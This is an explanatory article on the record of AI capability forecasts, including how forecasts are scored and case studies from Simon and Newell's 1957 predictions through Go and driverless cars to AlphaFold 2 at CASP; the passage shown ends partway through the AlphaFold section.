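# Predicting which tasks AI will be able to do next: the record of capability forecasts and why they miss

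## What is being forecast, and what counts as a failure?

Capability forecasting is the attempt to say in advance what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and by when. The questions are often quite concrete: when a program will beat the best human Go players, work out the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, or prove a theorem that a leading mathematics journal would publish. The answers come from five main sources:

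- Individual experts name a date, usually in a book, a talk or an interview.
- Surveys put the same questions to hundreds or thousands of AI researchers and pool the replies.
- Forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms collect probabilities from volunteers or bettors and score them once the outcome is known.
- Task lists rate jobs, or the tasks within them, by how far a given technology could do them.
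- Trend extrapolation measures a past rate of change and continues it.

### Three questions that get mixed up

People ask a forecaster for at least three different things, often without noticing the switch from one to another.

A forecaster may want to know how fast scores will rise on a task that AI can already partly do. Suppose the best system solved 20% of a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems for comparing AI systems) two years ago and solves 40% today. The forecaster can then extrapolate from that rate of improvement, and the disagreement is mostly about how long it will continue.

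People may want to know which tasks AI will be able to do first. How hard people find a task is a poor guide to this. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares multiplying ten-digit numbers, which most people cannot do in their heads, with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which anyone can do. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but only matched people at picking out the cats in the 2010s.

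Or they may want the date of one named breakthrough, such as AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that made accurate protein-structure prediction routine. A breakthrough like this either has or has not happened by a given day.

A forecaster who is good at one of these may not be good at the others. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI systems already do with some minimal competence, but a bad one for tasks they cannot do at all, because there is no trend to extend. His evidence is a handful of past cases, not a scored comparison of methods, but the distinction seems right. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report of a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) make a related distinction between individual breakthroughs, which they call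 unpredictable, and long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy, which has been regular enough for experts to use.

Even with good trend data, a forecaster who wants a date has to decide which trend leads to the event and what score on it would count as the event happening. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* raises this objection to people who expect AI to take over all remote work soon. They reason from the speed of recent progress, but there was no benchmark for automating remote work, so it was unclear which trend they were extrapolating.

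### Making a forecast checkable

A capability milestone is a stated task and standard of performance that an AI system either has or has not met. For example, "AI will master Go" could mean that an AI beats a champion, or that it beats the best players after training on only as many games as they have played. DeepMind's AlphaGo met the first standard in March 2016, when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. That same spring, Grace and colleagues asked their respondents about the second, harder standard. They noted that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee perhaps 50,000.

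Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether the forecast event has happened. Some of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey are almost specific enough to serve as their own criteria, such as a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. Others leave nearly everything undefined. One is a telephone banking service as good as human operators, "without annoying customers more than humans". To judge whether that had been achieved, someone would first have to choose the bank, the customers and a measure of annoyance.

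Old predictions rarely come with such rules, so later readers have to reconstruct them. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) explain how to do this fairly, by identifying the part of the claim that observation could contradict without making the claim stronger or weaker. They count Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 as already in the right form. That may be generous, since someone still has to choose the judges and the length of the conversation. Jürgen Schmidhuber's prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040 is harder to put in that form, because a reader has to go through his paper carefully to learn what would count as one.

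Vague words about likelihood cause the same problem as vague words about the event. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin surveyed 1,700 people, and the post *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that most of them put a "real possibility" somewhere between about 20% and about 80%. A forecaster who uses the phrase can claim credit if the event happens and escape blame if it doesn't.

Strict criteria have a drawback too, because they narrow what is being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), makes this point about prediction platforms. "Artificial general intelligence", roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, is too vague for a forecast to be judged right or wrong, so platforms substitute something they can verify. The substitute is usually easier to achieve,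 which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those of surveys that use a broader definition.

The date people quote from a survey or a platform is normally a median, the year by which a forecaster, or a group taken together, thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been met. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a larger survey from 2023, shows how such a date is calculated. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance 10% by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2060. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, to each respondent's three points. They then averaged the curves and took the year in which the average crossed 50%. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) fitted the same kind of curve in *Forecasting AI Progress*, but caution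 that it always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that the milestone may never be met.

A median date is therefore one point on a curve. In the invented example, the median is 2035, but the respondent also sees a one-in-ten chance of waiting beyond 2060.

### Feasible, demonstrated, in general use

"AI will be able to do X by 2030" can mean at least three things: that X will be feasible, that it will have been demonstrated, or that it will be in general use. These can be years apart. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when each task would be feasible. They told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-equipped laboratories could, if it chose to, get an AI system to do it in under a year. A milestone is demonstrated when somebody has achieved it and others can see that it was achieved. It is in general use when ordinary customers and employers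 rely on it.

Self-driving cars show how far apart these can be. According to the essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, began testing its cars on public roads more than fifteen years ago. The technology must have become feasible, at the modest standard of those tests, even earlier, on a date nobody recorded. Driverless cars now carry passengers in a number of cities, but people still drive on most journeys. Someone who predicted in 2008 that cars would drive themselves on public roads by 2012 was therefore right if they meant a demonstration, but wrong by well over a decade if they meant general use.

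Forecasts of feasibility are hard to check because nobody observes feasibility directly. Around 2012, for example, computer programs suddenly became much better at recognising objects in images. The same essay traces the scientific ideas behind this jump largely to the 1980s. The missing ingredient was the use of graphics processors, which made large neural networks practical to train and which researchers had only recently begun to try. We can't observe whether a rich laboratory could have got the same result in 2009 if it had pursued the method. A demonstration proves that a task was feasible by that date, but the lack of one proves very little, since perhaps nobody tried. Surveys often ask about feasibility, but critics then check for demonstrations, which makes forecasts look premature more often than they were.

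The gap between a demonstration and general use is easier to measure, though it varies widely. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. They also cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, and economists when its effects will appear. A computer scientist who expects general AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

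### Ways to miss

A forecast is too early if its date passes before the milestone is met, and too late if the milestone is met well before that date. These are the misses people remember and the easiest to score.

A forecaster can also get the order of tasks wrong. Someone in 1950 who ranked tasks by how much schooling they require would have rated recognizing cats in photographs as easier for a machine than multiplication. For some purposes, this is a worse mistake than getting the dates wrong. A college deciding which trades to keep teaching would get more use from a list whose dates are all ten years too early but in the right order than from one whose dates look accurate but are in the wrong order.

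A forecast can also fail by leaving out an ability that turns out to matter, and a forecaster's score won't reflect the omission because there is no prediction to check. Erdil reprints a table of what AI could do in 2016, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng published that year in *Harvard Business Review*. It leaves out question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities that stood out by 2025. Ng was describing the present, so the omission is not really his error, but a reader who expected AI in 2025 to do the same tasks, only better, would have missed these abilities. The survey that Grace and colleagues ran in the same year did include milestones for answering questions, writing simple Python code and competing in the Putnam mathematics contest. But it had nothing on making a picture from a written description or on protein structure, so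 it can't be used to judge whether its respondents foresaw AlphaFold 2.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasts that give probabilities instead of flat dates can be judged on calibration, among other things, rather than as right or wrong. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

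The usual overall measure is the Brier score, after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by announcing something other than what they believed. In its common modern form it is

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better: 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version adds up the error on "rain" and the error on "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2.)

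Suppose a forecaster gives 90%, 50% and 10% to three milestones, and AI systems meet none of them by the deadline. The scores are 0.9² = 0.81, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.1² = 0.01, so squaring penalizes the confident error much more heavily than the others. The average is about 0.36, worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% to everything.

It also gives forecasters their best (lowest) expected score when they report the probability they believe. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100%, she scores 0 when the event happens and 1 when it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.30. If she says 50%, she scores 0.25 either way.

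Brier's rain forecasts show both poor calibration and why good calibration is not enough. In a series of 85 forecasts, the forecasters were overconfident: when they put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. In another set of ten occasions, it rained on three. A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without being able to tell a wet day from a dry one, and would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored a little under 0.10 because they generally gave rain a higher chance on the wet days than on the dry ones.

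A single outcome can change a forecaster's score a great deal. If the 90% milestone had been met, the average across the three milestones would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.09, turning a poor score into an excellent one. An event given a 90% chance should fail to happen one time in ten, so one such failure is some evidence against the forecaster (it would be five times as likely if the true chance were 50%) but far from a refutation. The same failure would refute a forecast made with certainty. A missed median date is weaker evidence still, since about half of all milestones should arrive after their median dates.

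Deadlines also add noise. Zhang and colleagues describe an event that a forecaster thought likely by 7 July but that happened on 14 July. Scored against the deadline, the forecast is a bad miss, though most people would call it close, especially if it was made a year earlier. Forecasting a probability for every date, not just the one in the question, reduces this problem.

A longer record would fix these problems, but a record of AI milestones builds up slowly. The Weather Bureau could check its forecasts for six-hour periods within a day, whereas a question about theorem-proving may stay open for ten years. Small samples are also weaker evidence than they look. If a forecaster gives each of ten independent milestones a 50% chance, and every probability is right, three or fewer will still happen about one time in six. Milestones are seldom independent, because one general advance in method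 can bring several forward together, and one stalled line of research can hold several back. Ten misses may therefore reflect little more than a single mistake.

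## What became of the best-known predictions by individual experts?

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, wrote what are probably the field's most quoted predictions for a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh, where Simon delivered them on 14 November 1957. The published address, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), gives four things ten years to happen:

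- "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules keep it out of the competition;
- a computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
- a computer will "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
- psychologists will express most of their theories as computer programs, or as general descriptions of how such programs behave.

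All four predictions missed the ten-year deadline. Chess is the easiest to score, because IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the speech. No computer has ever held the title, so a literal reader might excuse Simon under his exception for rules that bar computers, but no program in 1967 was strong enough for such a rule to matter. Simon misjudged capability, since it is hard to believe that any laboratory in 1967 could have built a champion, however much it spent.

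The theorem prediction is harder to date because Simon didn't say what counts as an important theorem or how much help people could give the computer. Whether the music prediction came true depends on which critics one asks. The psychology prediction is about how psychologists would work rather than what computers could do.

The two very able people who made these predictions expected so much so soon because their program Logic Theorist had just proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a founding text of modern logic. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a combative paper that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote for the RAND Corporation, collects other examples of early excitement. In one, as Dreyfus tells it, a respected scientist praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The theorem was that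 an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and Pappus had published the proof around the year 300. The program's designer wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but machines were not doing so by 1963.

Dreyfus found the best explanation in a report by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel on machine translation. Researchers had quickly solved many problems and concluded that a working system was close, but those were the easy problems, and the few that remained were very hard. The number of problems solved is a misleading measure of progress if later problems are harder.

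In his *Letter to the Editor* (1958), the mathematician Richard Bellman joked that anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet in his own time should follow one rule: "Never make negative predictions." If forecasters do seek such honour, the public may hear too few negative forecasts. Bellman also called Simon and Newell's predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and they answered these charges in their own *Letter to the Editor* (1958).

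### Dreyfus loses at chess

Dreyfus was right that Simon would miss his deadline. With two years to go, he wrote, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He blamed the difficulty of judging whether a piece is in danger, which a program has to do to choose a move. That judgment depends on which pieces defend the piece, who is attacking and what stage the game has reached, and some of these things in turn depend on which pieces are in danger. A human player leaves the idea of danger vague and sharpens it only as far as the position requires. Dreyfus thought a digital computer must either use a crude definition and play badly or get stuck in the full, circular definition and never move.

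He used this argument to sort tasks by whether digital computers could do them. He thought they could play checkers, because a program could calculate far enough ahead. Chess and Go were among the tasks he thought they could handle only to a small extent, and he thought they could not understand ordinary language or recognize distorted patterns. He concluded that computers were near the limit of what they could do.

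Within two years Dreyfus had lost to a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, describes with some relish how he arranged the game and how easily the program won. A newsletter printed the moves next to his sentence about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction.

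Dreyfus has a case on the wording, since the sentence is in the present tense. But he had also said that the boundary was near, and Papert asks how Greenblatt's program affects that claim. If creditable tournament chess lies beyond the boundary, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary was unreliable. If it lies within the boundary, "near" covers better chess than most people can play. Dreyfus could always fall back on the second reading, because he had given neither a date nor a standard of play.

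Papert's memo is a polemic, but it explains Dreyfus's error convincingly. Dreyfus considered the most obvious way for a program to do a task, saw that it failed and inferred that no program could succeed. He also ignored the size of computers. Papert writes that his theory had room for "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Deep Blue later beat Kasparov largely by examining around 200 million positions a second, and neural networks on ordinary digital hardware learned to translate and to recognize distorted patterns.

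Simon and Dreyfus looked at the same few programs. Simon assumed that the programs' methods would keep working on harder problems, while Dreyfus assumed that nobody would find better methods or build much bigger machines.

### Go: from a hundred years to ten to two

The same kind of reasoning led people to overestimate how long computers would take to win at Go. In 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist and Go player Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and that it might take even longer. His reason, also reprinted in Smithsonian Magazine, was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of practice. That was a fair description of the programs of 1997, but it was little help in predicting those of 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. That year, the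 reporter who had interviewed Hut recalled in *To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army* that his 1997 article had been about why humans would long remain the champions.

People who built Go programs gave much shorter estimates, but these were still too long. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), whose own program had beaten a top professional on a small board, explain why the methods that won at chess did not work for Go. A chess player has roughly 40 possible moves at each turn and a Go player can have more than 250, so the number of continuations soon becomes unmanageable. No one could write a good rule for scoring a Go position, either. Counting the pieces is a reasonable start in chess, but the value of a Go stone depends on all the stones around it.

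From about 2005 programmers got round this with Monte Carlo tree search. The program tries a candidate move, finishes the game with random moves, and repeats this many times. If it wins 73% of the random games that begin with one move and 54% of those that begin with another, the first move is probably better. The program then spends more time on the promising moves. Go programs improved greatly, but by 2014 progress had slowed. The best could match top players on a 9-by-9 board, but were only strong amateurs on the full 19-by-19 board. One had beaten a top professional there, but only with a head start of four stones.

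Schaeffer and his co-authors expected programs to reach the level of grand masters "eventually", a prediction that no outcome could contradict. That same spring, Rémi Coulom, who had invented Monte Carlo tree search, was asked when a machine would beat a top professional without a head start. He guessed "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like making predictions.

It took about two years. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. The public heard about it only in January 2016, when Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the program in *AlphaGo*, and the match against Lee followed in March. AlphaGo still used tree search, but DeepMind had added neural networks that learned to suggest moves and judge positions. Schaeffer and his colleagues had recommended that programs skip judging positions because nobody could specify how to do it, but AlphaGo could learn how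 instead. Someone who carefully extrapolated the slow progress of the previous few years would therefore have predicted too late a date, and specialists were the people best placed to make that extrapolation.

In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, correctly predicted that a Go machine of world-champion strength could be built within ten years. But he expected it to win by the kind of intensive search Deep Blue had used, and AlphaGo relied heavily on what it had learned from games. His forecast shows why a correct date is only modest evidence that a forecaster understood how the advance would happen.

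### Radiologists and driverless cars

For a game, forecasters only have to predict what AI will be able to do, but for jobs and vehicles they also have to predict what hospitals, customers and regulators will do.

In the autumn of 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. His deadline was 2021, or late 2026 with the longer estimate.

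He was about half right on capability. Programs became as good as specialists at some well-defined kinds of image reading. In a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) used software to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, and the screening found at least as many cancers as the usual method. But a program that reads mammograms well doesn't do the rest of a radiologist's work, which includes reading many other kinds of scan, talking to other doctors and deciding which scan a patient needs.

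The advice was wrong about employment. Hospitals are still hiring and training radiologists in 2026. Deena Mousa (2025) reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year. A medical student who followed Hinton's advice in 2016 would have given up a specialty that was short of staff by the time she finished training. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis.

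The promises about driverless cars are more varied:

| Who and when | What they promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would be able to ride in driverless cars within five years | In 2017 Waymo began taking volunteers near Phoenix, with an employee at the wheel. It opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public there in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | A car without steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021 | Ford never put one into service, and Argo AI, the self-driving company it backed, closed in 2022 |
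| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla made no such drive by the deadline |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | There were none in 2020. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the car |

Brin's forecast was right if rides with an employee at the wheel count, and about three years too early if they don't. Musk's coast-to-coast drive was a demanding forecast of capability, because the car would have had to handle whatever it met on almost 3,000 miles of road. Waymo, by contrast, began with a small area that it had mapped in detail. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis depended on both capability and deployment, since even a car that could drive itself would have needed permission to carry passengers without a driver. As of 2026, driverless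 taxis are an ordinary service in some cities but absent from most.

These were also promises by people with something to sell. A company that names an early date can attract investors, engineers and customers, and it faces any consequences for missing that date only later, if at all. Ford's date partly described its own plans, which it was free to change. Such dates are not the best guesses of disinterested experts, and they are a poor basis for judging experts in general.

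### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala studied predictions of a machine with roughly human abilities in all areas, a broader achievement than any of these tasks. No such machine existed in 2012, so they couldn't measure how accurate the predictions were. Instead, they looked for signs of whether the predictors had any relevant knowledge.

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a research organization concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a date. Armstrong converted each dated prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which the probability reached 50% if the prediction gave probabilities, and the median expert's answer if it summarized a group. Some cases required judgment, as when a writer expected AI "within thirty years",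 which could be a range or an end date.

Experts' dates for human-level AI were commonly fifty years apart. Even so, 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) put it between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts (39%). One cynical explanation is that this is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant and far enough away that nobody will check the prediction during the forecaster's career. There was little support for another popular theory, that people predict AI for about the time of their own death in the hope that it will save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate a life expectancy for 55 of the forecasters, and only 12 of the dates fell within five years of it.

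Armstrong and Sotala then looked at the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. The time between when these predictions were made and the dates they gave followed the same pattern as in the rest, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a sign that the newer forecasts suffered from the old errors. This is only suggestive, because 15 is a small number and the same number of years counted from a later start is a different forecast. Someone who said "twenty years away" in 2012 could still turn out to be right, even though the same prediction was wrong in 1962.

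Armstrong and Sotala's stronger argument is that people who forecast human-level AI can't learn from feedback. Research on expert judgment finds that people become good at predicting when they do similar things repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, and these forecasters get no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress by insight. People can predict grind fairly well, as with the steady improvement of computer chips, but they are bad at predicting insight. Mathematicians, for example, seldom say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from the nineteenth century. Many forecasters reasoned that AI would arrive when computers matched the brain's processing power. This assumes that grind is enough, and they rarely gave a reason to think that no new ideas were needed.

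AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published a later assessment that is more favorable to the forecasters. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) reports that errors in the analysis cast doubt on the finding about experts and non-experts. Even if the finding held up, it would be weak evidence against the experts, since non-experts may repeat what experts tell them. The predicted dates vary so widely that many individual forecasts must be wrong, but the distribution as a whole could still be informative.

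Some of that spread may come from researchers defining human-level AI differently. AI Impacts gives the example of two who were asked about it. Pei Wang took it to mean a system that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, even if it behaves differently. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do around 80% of human jobs. Their dates could be decades apart without contradicting each other.

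AI Impacts finds two biases towards early dates. First, people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, which it thinks may shift the median by around two decades in the most optimistic groups. Second, people are more likely to announce, and editors to print, a prediction that AI is coming soon. AI Impacts thinks this probably makes published statements too optimistic, but by less than a decade. Both figures are rough guesses. The second bias is close to Bellman's complaint, and it affects any collection of predictions gathered from print.

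### Are the famous failures a fair sample?

People remember the predictions by Simon, Hut and Hinton partly because they missed by so much. Hsu's forecast for Go was right, but hardly anyone quotes it. If experts had made a thousand dated predictions and 900 had come true, a critic could still list a hundred failures. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that people who think long-range forecasting is possible usually list a few old predictions that look prescient, while those who doubt it list a few that look foolish.

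An audit avoids this by choosing the set of forecasts first and checking all of them. Richard Albright (2002) checked a 1967 list of 100 technical innovations that its compilers considered very likely by the end of the century. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright credited the difference to long, steady improvement in the underlying hardware, which is a kind of progress people can predict.

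Fye and colleagues (2013) examined a larger and more varied collection of technology forecasts and found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, contrary to the popular view that experts always expect things too early. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate, and quantitative methods predicted the timing of events better than expert judgment did. Kott and Perconti (2018) checked predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of around 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high.

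These results are more encouraging than the anecdotes, but Muehlhauser could not learn much from them when he looked for evidence to guide a large charitable funder. He commissioned the Fye team to examine forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The team registered its plan in advance and published the results as Mullins (2018), which he also found hard to interpret.

One difficulty was deciding what counts as a hit. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether Deep Blue qualifies, or a program that does well only on IQ tests. Even exact forecasts can be hard to score. One from 1972 put carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the real figure was about 370, which could be judged a miss or an impressive forecast. The percentage of hits an audit reports depends on many such decisions.

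The old forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration.

The most serious problem is that a hit rate means little without some idea of how hard the questions were. Anyone can achieve a high one with easy predictions, such as that the world's population will still be above five billion in ten years. A hit rate needs a baseline, such as a simple continuation of the trend or a poll of educated people at the time, and the old studies seldom have one. Muehlhauser did not find the models of random guessing in the Fye and Mullins studies a convincing substitute. So we can't directly compare Albright's 80% for computing with Simon's zero out of four. To tell whether Simon and Newell were unusually bad judges or had just picked unusually hard questions, we would need to know what other informed people in 1957 expected on the same four points, and nobody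 seems to have asked them.

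## Could anyone have timed AlphaFold 2?

The record is much better for protein-structure prediction than for the milestones Simon and Newell chose in 1957. Researchers have tested their programs on the same kind of problem every two years since 1994. One specialist published a dated forecast two years before AlphaFold 2 appeared and later explained why he had been wrong.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment is slow and expensive, and sometimes fails. Since the order determines the shape, a computer should in principle be able to work out the shape from the order. By 2020, researchers had spent about half a century trying to get computers to do this.

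### A blind test and a score out of 100

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but their methods did badly in real use, and some groups may have already known the structures they claimed to predict. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and his colleagues started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a test designed to rule this out. As Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, the organizers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have found, or are about to find, but have not released. Teams get only the amino acid sequences and send back predicted structures. Independent assessors compare these with the experimental structures without knowing which team made which prediction.

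The main score is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". The assessors' software lays the model over the experimental structure as closely as it can, then measures how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its proper place. Let P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ be the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the length of a short chemical bond). Then

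GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A model with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its atoms within the four distances scores 70. As a rough guide, a random model scores about 20, a model with the right overall shape about 50, and an accurate one about 70. Above 80, more of the details are also correct. A score of 100 is unrealistic because experimental structures contain errors. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), the organizers' report on the 2020 round, treats scores above about 90 as competitive with experiment.

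A target is much easier if experimenters have already found the structure of a related protein, because a program can use it as a template. The hardest targets, which CASP calls "free modelling", have no detectable relative of known structure. Progress on these is the best measure of whether programs can predict a structure without a template.

### Flat years, then fast ones

In the first round, the models of the hardest targets were essentially random. After the second, *The New York Times* ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0", and one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Over the next few rounds, programs became better at finding distantly related proteins to use as templates, but then progress almost stopped. Lupas and colleagues date the standstill from about 2002 to 2016. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi describes roughly ten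 flat years before 2012 and the first signs of progress in 2014. Some researchers wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem.

The next advance came from evolutionary data. Biologists can line up the sequences of related proteins from many species and look for positions that tend to change together. These positions may touch in the folded protein, since a mutation in one would then often require a matching mutation in the other. For years this worked poorly because many correlations are indirect. If A touches B and B touches C, A and C can also seem linked. From about 2010, new methods separated direct links from indirect ones much better by analysing all the pairs together.

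These methods made little difference in 2014, because most of the hard targets had too few known relatives, but they worked well in 2016. By then researchers had also begun to feed the correlations into deep neural networks, which use the whole pattern to predict which amino acids touch. The precision of the best contact predictions rose from 26.7% in 2014 to 74.4% in 2018, according to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*.

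DeepMind first entered the contest in 2018, with the first version of AlphaFold, and won. Most earlier programs predicted only whether two amino acids touched. AlphaFold's network predicted how far apart they were, giving a probability for each range of distances. DeepMind turned these probabilities into a smooth function that was lowest when the distances were most plausible, and a standard algorithm adjusted the chain's shape to lower the function's value until it reached a folded structure. The team had started with more complicated ways of folding the chain and discovered only halfway through the contest that this simple one was enough.

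Even then, insiders struggled to forecast a few weeks ahead. Jinbo Xu, who had led the move to deep learning, had also switched from predicting contacts to predicting distances. He posted a paper about the new method shortly before the 2018 results came out, and AlQuraishi recalls talk among researchers that Xu would win.

### AlQuraishi's forecast

AlQuraishi was well placed to make a forecast because he had entered his own program in the 2018 contest and sat on its deep learning panel. He estimated that AlphaFold's gain over the previous best score for the hardest targets was about 1.8 times the recent average gain. The second-placed group's gain was almost exactly the average.

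If the trend continued with AlphaFold's result included, he wrote, the average score on the hardest targets might reach about 85 in two more rounds, or four years. At that point, one could call the problem of predicting a protein's overall shape solved. He gave no probability and warned that "we have no real reason to believe" the trend would continue without new ideas. Experimenters were not producing new structures at an increasing rate, so researchers could not rely on new data alone to improve their programs. He also suspected that people had left the meeting slightly too optimistic, since the field could gain only once from the arrival of DeepMind's engineering.

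In his post on the next contest, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi recalled a second forecast that he had not written down in 2018. He had not expected programs to get the fine details right, with scores above 90 for most targets, until the late 2020s. He might even have said that this would require simulating the physics of the atoms. Because he recalled this after a great surprise, it deserves less weight than his published forecast, but it fits what others believed. In 2008, CASP had added a separate category for refining models, on the assumption that atomic accuracy would need physics or something like it. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that the 2020 results suggest this assumption was wrong.

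A forecast of the late 2020s was also reasonable given the scores available in 2018. A stricter score, GDT_HA, halves all four distances. *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018), a blogger's summary of AlQuraishi's post, reports a rise on this score from 27 in 2016 to 40 in 2018. If the score kept rising 13 points every two years, it would reach 53 in 2020 and not pass 90 until 2026.

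### What happened in 2020

AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 92.4 across all its targets, and only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. Half of its models had a typical error of less than 1.6 ångströms in the position of the chain, whereas AlQuraishi had expected about 4 ångströms by 2022. Just before he saw the results, he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved and guessed a median of around 80, which was still about 12 points too low.

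DeepMind had redesigned the program. The first AlphaFold, like its rivals, reduced the aligned sequences to statistics about pairs of positions before feeding them to the network. AlphaFold 2's network worked on the sequences themselves. It used attention, a technique from language processing, to pick out the useful sequences and make a rough map of distances, which then guided where it applied attention next. Another part of the network adjusted the positions of the atoms directly in three dimensions. DeepMind trained the whole system together, from sequence to finished structure, so that every part learned to improve the final shape instead of an intermediate quantity.

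The assessors could hardly believe the results. One of them, Nick Grishin, said in August 2020 that the anonymous group was either close to solving the folding problem or had cheated. Lupas and colleagues could check for cheating with a membrane protein whose structure they had failed to work out from their X-ray data for almost ten years. There was no solved structure for anyone to copy. They solved it readily using AlphaFold 2's model of the protein as a starting point.

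On 30 November 2020, CASP announced that an AI system had solved a problem scientists had worked on for half a century. AlQuraishi agreed, at least for single chains of ordinary proteins.

### How large was the surprise?

AlQuraishi's published forecast of 85 was for the hardest class of targets, where DeepMind put AlphaFold 2's median at about 87. The median people usually quote, 92.4, is the wrong number to compare with his forecast because it covers all the targets, including easy ones with good templates.

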